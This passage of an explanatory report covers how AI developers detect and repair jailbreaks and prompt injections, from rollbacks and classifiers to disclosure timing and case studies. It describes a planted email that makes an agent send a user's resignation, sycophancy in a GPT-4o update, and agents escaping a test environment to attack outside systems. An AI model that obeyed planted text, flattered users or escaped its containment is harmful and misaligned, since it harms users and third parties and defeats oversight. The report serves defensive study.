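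If the same company had no one on duty, it would open the email at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after it arrived. At the same pace, the engineer would turn off web access at 11:30, and the criminals would have had the whole weekend to collect passwords. The company could argue that it wasn't legally aware of the problem until Monday, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, describes the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty as depending on knowledge. That argument wouldn't help the customers. The company could also acknowledge the report on Wednesday and still meet a promise to reply within three business days.

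Friday's email might instead contain a universal jailbreak that produces working instructions for a weapon and that only the finder has used. This could be more dangerous than the stolen passwords, but it would probably start none of the four deadlines, because nobody has exploited it and no harm has occurred. Whether anyone deals with it before Monday would then depend entirely on the company's own arrangements.

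## Repairing a model that is already in use

When a team blocks a jailbreak, the model usually still contains the knowledge that the jailbreak exposed. Other people can look for another way to reach it, and expert testers have so far kept finding one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

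Getting past a model's safeguards has become harder, at least where companies have tried hardest to prevent it. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, by having experts try to get help with biological misuse from each. The experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness for the older model, but more than seven hours and a new technique for the newer one, about 40 times the effort. The comparison covers only two models, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

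More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attacks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. It attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

Results from 2026 on cyberattacks are similar. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of the next model in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced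 those attacks and added mitigations.

FAR.AI had less success with the same model. Three weeks after OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of any universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol at $14,000 or more. FAR.AI may have attacked a version in which OpenAI had already closed the holes the institute had found. No developer has yet shown that it can stop every attack, so it makes sense to judge a repair by how much time and money it adds to the next one.

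### Six ways to respond

The table lists the six main ways the developer of a hosted model can respond, roughly in order of speed. OpenAI has published the timing of one rollback, and the other times are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Measure | Time | Whom it protects | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | Potential victims of that one user, until he opens another account | Anyone banned by mistake loses the whole service |
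| Switch off a tool | Minutes to hours | Every user of the agent, against harm done through that tool | Nobody can use the tool for ordinary work |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Every user, if the earlier version lacks the flaw | Users lose the newer version's improvements |
| Filter known patterns | Hours to days | Every user, against wording close to the known attack | Some harmless requests match the pattern |
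| Retrain a classifier | Days | Every user, against the known attack and many variants | Some harmless requests look suspicious to the classifier |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Everyone who uses the new version, in any product | The model may get worse at something else |

A team normally combines these measures. In the Friday evening example, turning off the agent's web access stops the theft of passwords, but customers will soon want it back. The team might restore access over the weekend behind a filter for the known text, then replace the filter with a retrained classifier the following week.

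Banning an account removes one person but leaves the technique working for everyone else. It is also a severe penalty for someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a toxicologist. OpenAI has added a milder option by training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A toxicologist flagged by mistake would lose some answers but keep the account.

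Developers can also take milder steps than switching off a tool. Fortune (2025) describes two in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. In "logged out mode", the agent works without the user's account credentials, so planted text can't make it empty the user's inbox. "Watch Mode" is meant to keep the user alert while the agent is on a sensitive site. Both make the agent less convenient, since much of what people want from it involves their own accounts.

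A developer can also instruct the agent to ask for confirmation before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's safety tests, explains that the rules for when to ask are in the instructions given to the model with each conversation. OpenAI can therefore tighten them quickly without retraining the model. However, the model doesn't follow them perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for asking before financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations.

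Retraining the model is the slowest measure, but it also protects users of products without a classifier. Retraining can disrupt other behaviour, so a developer who trains the model to ignore planted instructions has to check that it still follows the user's instructions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented rollback. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable:

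| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | They began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Changing it reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback, which they carried out gradually to keep the service stable. On the Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman posted that all free users had the old version back but paying users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI therefore withdrew the update almost completely within about four days of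 its full release, and spent about half of that time working out that it had a problem.

A developer can roll back a model without knowing what caused the problem. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked good alone had combined to cause the flattery. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Finding out how much each change contributed could have taken weeks, but the company already knew that the previous version behaved better.

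Rolling back the update also removed any improvements it had made, which were meant to include better use of memory and fresher data. A rollback does nothing if the older version has the same weakness, as it often will with a jailbreak. It could even remove safeguards that the developer has added since.

The episode also shows that retraining can introduce a flaw nobody was looking for. The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A developer who retrains a model to fix a jailbreak runs the same risk, which is a good reason not to rush this step.

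### Learning from one observed attack

With a new jailbreak, there may be no safe version to return to, so the developer has to make the system recognise the technique, perhaps from a single example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this could work. Many published defences were supposed to resist every attack, but researchers had broken some of them within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed at first and concentrating on blocking similar ones quickly.

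The researchers used six families of jailbreak, each based on one technique, such as writing requests in code or leading up to them gradually over a conversation. They ran each family against 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the defences to learn from. They then tested the defences against the same techniques with 100 different requests, and against altered versions with another 100. If the observed attack used one code, for example, the altered version used another. The altered attacks imitate someone who changes a technique after the developer has blocked it.

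Each system under attack had an input classifier, Llama-Guard-2, that checked requests before they reached the main model. The three main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. One family of attacks never worked on GPT-4o, so Peng and colleagues left it out for that model.

A single example is too little to train a classifier on. Peng and colleagues therefore gave each observed jailbreak to another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and told it to summarise the technique and then write new prompts that used it for other harmful purposes. They made 1,000 attempts per family, some of which didn't produce a faithful copy, and call this process jailbreak proliferation. They then gave the results, along with harmless requests, to five defences:

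| Defence | How it uses the generated variants | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Very good on known attacks, much worse on altered ones |
| Guard fine-tuning | Further training teaches the input classifier to recognise the attacks | Best on both, with little increase in refusals |
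| Embedding | A simple statistical classifier works on a numerical summary of each request | Lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | The input classifier sees the five most similar known attacks when it judges a request | Held up better than regex and embedding on altered attacks |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder that the system adds to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on known ones, but gained little from more variants |

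With one example per family, guard fine-tuning reduced the success rate of known attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. Peng and colleagues also give these results as reductions of 99.6% and 93.6%. A defence that divides the success rate by k removes this share of successful attacks:

1 − 1/k

A reduction by a factor of 240 is a reduction of 99.6%, and a factor of 15 gives 93.3%. A reduction of 93.6% corresponds to a factor of about 15.6, which fits "more than 15". If 1,000 known attacks and 1,000 altered ones would have succeeded without the repair, about four of the known ones and 64 of the altered ones would still succeed after it. An attacker who changes the technique a little would succeed about 16 times as often as one who doesn't.

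Most of the benefit came from generating variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the known and altered tests. With the full set of variants, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest reduced the success rate by about 40%, though a more capable model wasn't always better. These results are encouraging for response teams, because generating more text is easier than finding more real attacks. The final training set was small, at 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless.

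The experiment is an early result with models that are now old. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, while a real attacker can keep probing the repaired system until something works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the defence learns might design an attack around it, so 93.6% could overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

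### Whether anyone notices the attack

The method also needs an example to start from. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the system has sent it, but not while the model is writing it. They reason that a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run during a conversation, particularly if a person has to do it. In the experiment, they simply gave the defences attacks that had worked.

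Whether the assumption holds depends on how many people use the jailbreak. Suppose the developer has an independent 1% chance of noticing each successful use. If people share a jailbreak online and use it 1,000 times, the developer is almost certain to notice. If one careful person uses it privately to get 20 answers, the chance of noticing is about 18%. Rapid response should therefore work much better against popular jailbreaks than against secret ones, which may belong to the most dangerous users.

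Peng and colleagues discuss a related limit, which is that a repair comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. The approach suits cases in which an attacker needs a long series of answers, or in which people try a new technique on something trivial before using it for something dangerous. If someone first uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot swear, the developer may be able to block it before anyone uses it to build a weapon. A developer that ignores reports of trivial outputs loses this chance to act early.

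Outside finders can fill some gaps in monitoring. A finder who reports a secret jailbreak supplies the one example the method needs, even if the developer's staff would never have noticed it. This is a strong practical reason to accept jailbreak reports even when no harm has been proven.

### What developers have deployed since

OpenAI runs its own attacks on its browser agent so that it can start repairs before someone else attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained to find prompt injections by trial and error. The attacker can test a possible injection on a simulated agent and see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one demonstration, text planted in an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked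 for an out-of-office reply.

When the automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for improvements to its monitoring and instructions. By December 2025, OpenAI had sent one retrained version to all Atlas users. It can also feed attacks by real criminals into the same process. This goes further than Peng and colleagues did, since OpenAI searches for the attacks itself and retrains the agent as well as the safeguards around it. But OpenAI doesn't state how long a repair takes or how much it reduces the attacks' success rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the process works. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

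Classifiers have improved too. The strongest evidence is that more than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers produced one full success. In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that defeated them.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer before the model finishes it. According to the system card, other software blocks unsafe outputs in real time in some conversations or looks for suspicious patterns across several. Developers can now do some of the checking that Peng and colleagues assumed would have to wait.

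Later review is still necessary, and this may make it harder. Any attack that still succeeds has already got past the live classifiers, so a similar classifier run an hour later would probably miss it too. The later check needs to work differently, for example by looking at a month of an account's activity or having a specialist read a sample.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after the launch. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says such searches helped its safeguards cover more universal jailbreaks. Most of these claims come from the companies that sell the models. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic says the updated classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the reported exploit in over 99% of cases, close to the rate Peng and colleagues measured for known attacks. No comparable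 public figure exists for how any of these newer systems handle altered attacks, which are a harder test.

### The cost of blocking the wrong people

A low error rate can still affect a lot of people. If users send a system 10 million harmless requests a day and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it stops

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000

harmless requests every day. Suppose the system also receives 1,000 real attacks a day and the filter stops 95% of them. It then blocks 50,950 requests in total, of which 950 are attacks. Fewer than one in 50 of the blocked requests is malicious, so staff who banned everyone the filter stopped would ban mostly innocent people.

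The errors also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes may never see one, while a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who tests her own company's network may see several a day. An average over all users does not show this difference. Peng and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT requests. Its creators had filtered out inappropriate content, so it may contain few of the borderline requests that are most likely to be wrongly refused. Peng and colleagues had also used harmless requests from WildChat to train the defences, and they note that this probably explains part of the good result.

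Temporary filters add to the problem when nobody removes them. Twenty filters that each wrongly block 0.025% of harmless requests would together block up to 0.5%, or another 50,000 a day. It would be sensible to give every emergency filter an expiry date and to delete it once a retrained classifier covers the same attack.

OpenAI accepted more wrongful blocks for GPT-5.6. The system card says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this can get in the way of honest users. Security professionals' ordinary work can look much like an attack, so the tenfold increase doesn't show how much of the additional blocking was justified. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that a preview of the model would help it learn whether "legitimate users can still complete normal work reliably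 and efficiently".

To help people whose requests are wrongly blocked, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked request on a less capable model. If that model can answer nine out of ten of the wrongly blocked requests well enough, the number of people affected in the example falls from 50,000 to 5,000. Attackers can also retry, but they get only the help that the weaker model could already have given them. The company also has programmes that give vetted defenders access to the most sensitive capabilities. These help professionals who have an employer and time to apply, but probably not a student whose assignment is due the next day.

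The acceptable number of wrongful blocks depends on what the filter prevents. Blocking 50,000 harmless requests a day for a week may be worth it to stop a jailbreak that produces working instructions for making a pathogen, but clearly not to stop a chatbot from swearing.

### Repairing an open-weight model

All six measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Existing copies of an open-weight model would still work even if every official site deleted the file, and anyone with a copy can remove or leave out the safeguards. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

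The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but this only helps if users want to install it. A hospital whose agent obeys planted instructions is harmed by the flaw, so it has good reason to update once it hears about the problem. The developer can treat this much like a software vulnerability and publish a new version with a clear advisory. But someone who uses a jailbreak to get weapon instructions has no reason to replace the model that provides them. New versions can therefore protect people from prompt injection and harmful flattery, but do little against deliberate misuse.

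Developers can also supply safeguards for others to run. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues defended, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, have open weights, and so does the classifier they retrained. A company that offers an open-weight model to the public could therefore repair its service in the same way. The model's original developer could make this easier by publishing an updated classifier whenever someone reports a new attack. It would also make sense to warn large hosting companies directly and ask them to replace the flawed version, since many people use open-weight models through these companies without downloading them.

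Because a developer can do little to repair a model after publishing its weights, it has to do more beforehand. It can run the model as a hosted service for several months, invite attacks, and publish the weights only after addressing the weaknesses that the attacks reveal. But these repairs have to be in the model itself and be harder to remove than refusal training. Some researchers therefore try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data.

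In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported early evidence that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones. In October 2026 the institute published a study of this method in open-weight models that work with proteins. The study found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable under further training. Someone who obtains the right data may be able to teach the model what its developer left out.

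Open-weight models also limit how long repairs to hosted models can hold back misuse. The institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once attackers can do the same harm with an open-weight model, they no longer need to jailbreak the hosted one. Until then, defenders can use the stronger hosted model to find and patch vulnerabilities in their software.

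## How fast a response has to be

How quickly a developer has to respond depends mostly on who else knows about the flaw or could soon find it. Users are in danger throughout the exposure window, which opens when someone could first exploit the flaw, possibly months before the first report. A response team can easily time its work from that report to the repair, but this measurement leaves out any earlier exposure.

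### The four stages of the exposure window

The length of the window is the sum of four times:

T = T(detect) + T(triage) + T(mitigate) + T(roll out)

Detection ends when someone who can act on the flaw learns of it. Triage ends when the team has reproduced the flaw and ranked it. Mitigation ends when the team has a measure that works, and roll-out ends when that measure protects users.

Suppose detection takes 20 days, triage two, mitigation five and roll-out one, for a total of 28 days. A tool that makes mitigation ten times faster saves 4.5 days, or 16% of the window. Halving the detection time saves ten days, or 36%. In general, if a stage takes up a share s of the window and the team makes it k times faster, the new window is this fraction of the old one:

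1 − s + s/k

Even instant mitigation would save only 18% in this example.

In the Friday evening example, the team turned off the agent's web access two and a half hours after the researcher's email. If criminals had already been using the flaw for ten days, those hours were only about 1% of the time they had to use it, so a faster response could hardly have shortened that time. But if nobody had been on duty until Monday, they could have kept using the flaw all weekend.

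The same imbalance appears in software, where researchers have measured some of the stages. Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Once a patch is released for software on office computers, it can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to research cited in *SoK*, a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) of how AI is changing vulnerability research.

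AI tools have made it much faster to find software vulnerabilities, but the later stages have barely changed. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They also sampled 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that gives vendors 120 days to produce a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

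Anthropic has run into this problem in its search for flaws in open-source software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that its models had found by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629. Some of those reports were only days old, so the number of patches will rise. But Anthropic describes human triage as the rate-limiting step, so a model that found possible vulnerabilities twice as fast would mainly lengthen the queue for triage.

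The developer of a hosted AI model can roll out a fix in only hours or days, so the slow stages are more likely to be detection, triage and mitigation. For an open-weight model, roll-out may never finish.

Outsiders can rarely check how long each stage of a vendor's response takes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found that none had a published date for when the vendor received or acknowledged a report. After excluding unreliable dates, they had 59 cases in which the evidence of a patch came after the evidence of an attack. The median gap was 7.6 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 22 days. Most of the attack dates record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which happens after the attacks begin, so the real gaps may well be longer. But the patch dates can also be late, which would make the real gaps shorter, because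 they often record when a distributor packaged the fix.

### Success as an order of events

A short window can still be too long, and a long one can be harmless if no attacker ever finds the flaw. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, therefore judge disclosure by the order in which things happen. Their model has six events, to which the table adds a possible meaning for a jailbreak of a hosted model:

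| Event | Meaning for a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| V: the vendor becomes aware | The developer learns of the technique |
| F: a fix is ready | A retrained classifier blocks it in tests |
| D: the fix is deployed | The classifier is running on the live service |
| P: the public becomes aware | Outsiders learn that the jailbreak exists |
| X: an exploit is public | Someone posts the prompt |
| A: someone observes attacks | There is evidence that people are using it to cause harm |

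Having a fix ready and deploying it are separate events because of services like hosted AI. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* explains that customers who install their own software must hear about a fix before they can use it. A company that runs the software itself can deploy a fix without telling anyone.

Six events can occur in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but most of these are impossible. A vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, or deploy a fix that isn't ready. Requiring V, F and D to come in that order leaves 120. The model also assumes that a vendor learns of a flaw as soon as the public does, and that publishing an exploit immediately makes the public aware. These two assumptions leave the 70 possible orders given in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*.

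CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 preferences for which of two events should come first. For example, the vendor should know before the public does, and a fix should be ready before attacks begin. CERT/CC also prefers a public exploit to come before attacks, because attackers have a bigger advantage when nobody else has seen the exploit they are using, but it doesn't recommend publishing exploits. In the best order, the vendor learns of the vulnerability (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public learns of the vulnerability (P), an exploit becomes public (X) and attacks begin (A). This order satisfies all 12 preferences, while the worst, A, X, P, V, F, D, satisfies none.

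An AI developer can reasonably define success as having protection in place before the attack is public or in use, meaning D comes before both X and A. It doesn't matter much whether the public hears about the flaw before or after D, provided nobody can use what they hear. By this definition, 11 of the 70 orders are successes.

CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each preference would hold if every event that could happen next were equally likely. A fix would be deployed before the public knew of the vulnerability in 3.7% of cases, before an exploit was public in 16.7%, and before attacks in 18.7%. Adding up CERT/CC's figures for the 11 successful orders gives a 5.6% chance, or about one in 18, of success by luck alone. This is a baseline for judging a team's record, not a forecast, because real events are not equally likely.

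Software vendors have a fix ready before the public knows about a vulnerability far more often than the 11.1% of cases expected by chance. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the vendor's fix came before disclosure in 77.56% of the cases it examined, by 16.63 days on average. That result is from before AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, and it doesn't measure how many attackers found the vulnerabilities first.

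The model fits AI flaws less well in two ways. It treats deploying a fix as a single event, but a repaired classifier may stop the original jailbreak and still miss an altered version, as Peng and colleagues found. "Attacks observed" also depends on someone noticing the attacks. If one person is quietly using a jailbreak, the developer may record a success even though the attack came before the fix.

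If attackers know about a flaw before the developer does, no response can be fast enough to count as a success, though a fast one can still reduce the number of victims. To do better next time, the developer has to find such flaws earlier, through its own testing or by making it easier for outsiders to report them.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

When a finder reports a flaw that nobody seems to have exploited, the team doesn't know how much time it has. The finder might leak it, or someone else might find it independently. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, the chance that someone else has found the flaw after t days is

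P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/m)

where m is the mean time to rediscovery. Two made-up values of m show how much depends on it:

| Mean time to rediscovery | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |
| 60 days | 11% | 39% | 78% |

A team can also turn the formula round and ask how long it may take if it will accept a risk p:

t = −m × ln(1 − p)

To keep the risk to 5%, a response has to come within 94 days if m is five years, and within three days if m is 60 days. A 90-day embargo is therefore short enough in the first case but far too long in the second.

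Before AI tools, rediscovery seemed to be slow. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At a constant rate, this implies a mean time to rediscovery of about 17 years and a 1.4% risk of it within 90 days. The five-year value in the table is therefore rather pessimistic for the period before AI tools.

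Maintainers of open-source software describe a very different situation in 2026. A member of the security list for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) writes in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a comment on the news site LWN, that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct. Duplicate reports from different people, which he says had never happened before, were arriving daily. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools.

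Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, comes closest to giving a rate. He works on Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, and estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once, but he doesn't say over what period. If the second report always came within 90 days, m would be about 220 days; at 30 days, m would be about 74 days, close to the 60 days in the table. Both values are rough estimates because they rest on one developer's impression of one project.

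Duplicates matter most when they arrive before the fix. A contributor to the oss-security mailing list, where developers discuss flaws in open-source software, reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same problems within the embargo period. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes how a parallel discovery in May 2026 ended the embargo on a serious Linux flaw early. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. People write about such cases because they went wrong, so the cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is.

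A second finder isn't necessarily an attacker. As someone on the oss-security mailing list (2026) pointed out, a well-meaning second finder sends a duplicate report, while a hostile one attacks during the embargo. If a share q of rediscoverers are hostile, the chance that at least one hostile person has found the flaw after t days is

1 − exp(−qt/m)

If the mean time to rediscovery (m) is 60 days and one rediscoverer in ten is hostile (q = 0.1), the risk that a hostile party finds the vulnerability within 90 days is 14%, compared with 78% if every rediscoverer is hostile. Nobody can measure q directly, because hostile finders don't report what they find.

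### Why the rate isn't constant

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and stays that way. Tests of AI models contradict the first assumption. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheaper models the files that contained known vulnerabilities and checked whether the models could find them. All ten found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and none found another 11. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 were in C, a language common in operating systems.

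For a while, other models may be unable to find some of the flaws that a powerful model has found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, even though each model was told which file to look in. Even the same model doesn't find the same flaws every time. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found over two runs.

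When some flaws are much easier to find than others, much of the danger falls in the first few days. Suppose half of all flaws have a mean time to rediscovery of ten days, and the other half five years. Other people will have found 25% of the flaws after a week and 52% after 90 days. A team that assumed a constant rate of rediscovery and fitted it to the 90-day figure would predict only 6% for the first week.

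The mixture also means that the longer a flaw goes without being rediscovered, the less likely it is to be an easy one. In this example, about 95% of the flaws that nobody has rediscovered after 30 days belong to the hard half. This is reassuring only until the tools improve. When a company releases a stronger model, thousands of people may run it on the same code in the same week, and a flaw that had been hard to find becomes easy for all of them.

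These figures are all about software, and jailbreaks may behave differently. Most users could not develop a jailbreak that took experts seven hours, but a popular chatbot has a huge number of users who might try. People also share techniques and adapt them to new models. A developer could estimate its own rate by recording how often unconnected people report the same technique, and the time between their reports. This would miss anyone who kept the technique to themselves.

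### ChatGPT Agent: fixed within one business day

In the fastest of four recent responses, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of what the companies announced on 6 October 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on the web. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled a user's session remotely and impersonated the user. Whittaker says that CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time.

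That day covers triage, mitigation and roll-out, but not the time CAISI took to find the flaws after they appeared. This was probably the longest stage, since finding flaws almost always takes more than a day. But if no attacker found them first, the response succeeded by the definition above, however long the flaws had existed.

OpenAI had several advantages here. A team of experts it already worked with found the vulnerability, so it didn't have to check who they were or whether they were serious. Their demonstration worked often enough to reproduce in a few attempts. Part of the attack relied on traditional software flaws, which engineers can locate and correct. OpenAI also runs the agent on its own servers.

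Other findings from the same collaboration seem to have needed more work. Whittaker reports that attacks on Anthropic's classifiers by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute led Anthropic to change the architecture of its safeguards as well as improve particular filters. OpenAI once fixed two flaws in a day, but developers shouldn't be expected to redesign their safeguards that quickly.

### Claude Fable 5: suspended in hours, restored in weeks

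With Fable 5, the first protective step was also fast, but almost everything else took much longer:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21pm Eastern time | Anthropic received a US government order applying export controls to both models |
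| 9:59pm the same day | One user's access to Fable 5 stopped |
| Friday 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 |

The times on 12 June come from *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post by a software developer who quoted Anthropic's announcement and ran a script that tried the model about once a minute until it failed. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

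The government evidently thought the danger was serious enough to justify export controls. The order cited national security but, according to the announcement Willison quotes, gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. If the same technique had also unlocked the model's strongest abilities, every hour of access might have helped someone attack real systems.

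Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. On the evening of the order, it described the vulnerabilities as simple and already known, and said that other public models could find them. In a fuller account on 30 June, it said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could also produce the exploit code. It described the behaviour as routine defensive work that its classifiers had been blocking only as a precaution. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

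The longest stage was the 18 days between the suspension and the end of the controls. During that time Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier. In effect, the government had ordered the mitigation before the triage. The public dates don't show how long each task took, but a developer can usually retrain a classifier in days, so agreeing on the danger and the remedy probably took much of the time.

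Anthropic claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admits that it also wrongly flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user usually still gets an answer, but a worse one.

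The suspension deprived all of Fable 5's users of the model for more than two weeks and took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend software. The fast shutdown was worth this disruption if the government was right about the danger, but it prevented very little harm if Anthropic is right. With a shared severity scale, which the companies began drafting afterwards, the two sides might settle such a disagreement in days.

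Anthropic has also announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Both steps should shorten the time between a report and the first protection. They would have helped less with the Amazon report, where the dispute was over the finding's severity.

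### Hugging Face and Medicare: the delay in finding out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when the agents exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. They then attacked several outside systems, as Lbath and colleagues recount, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it give the sequence:

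| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
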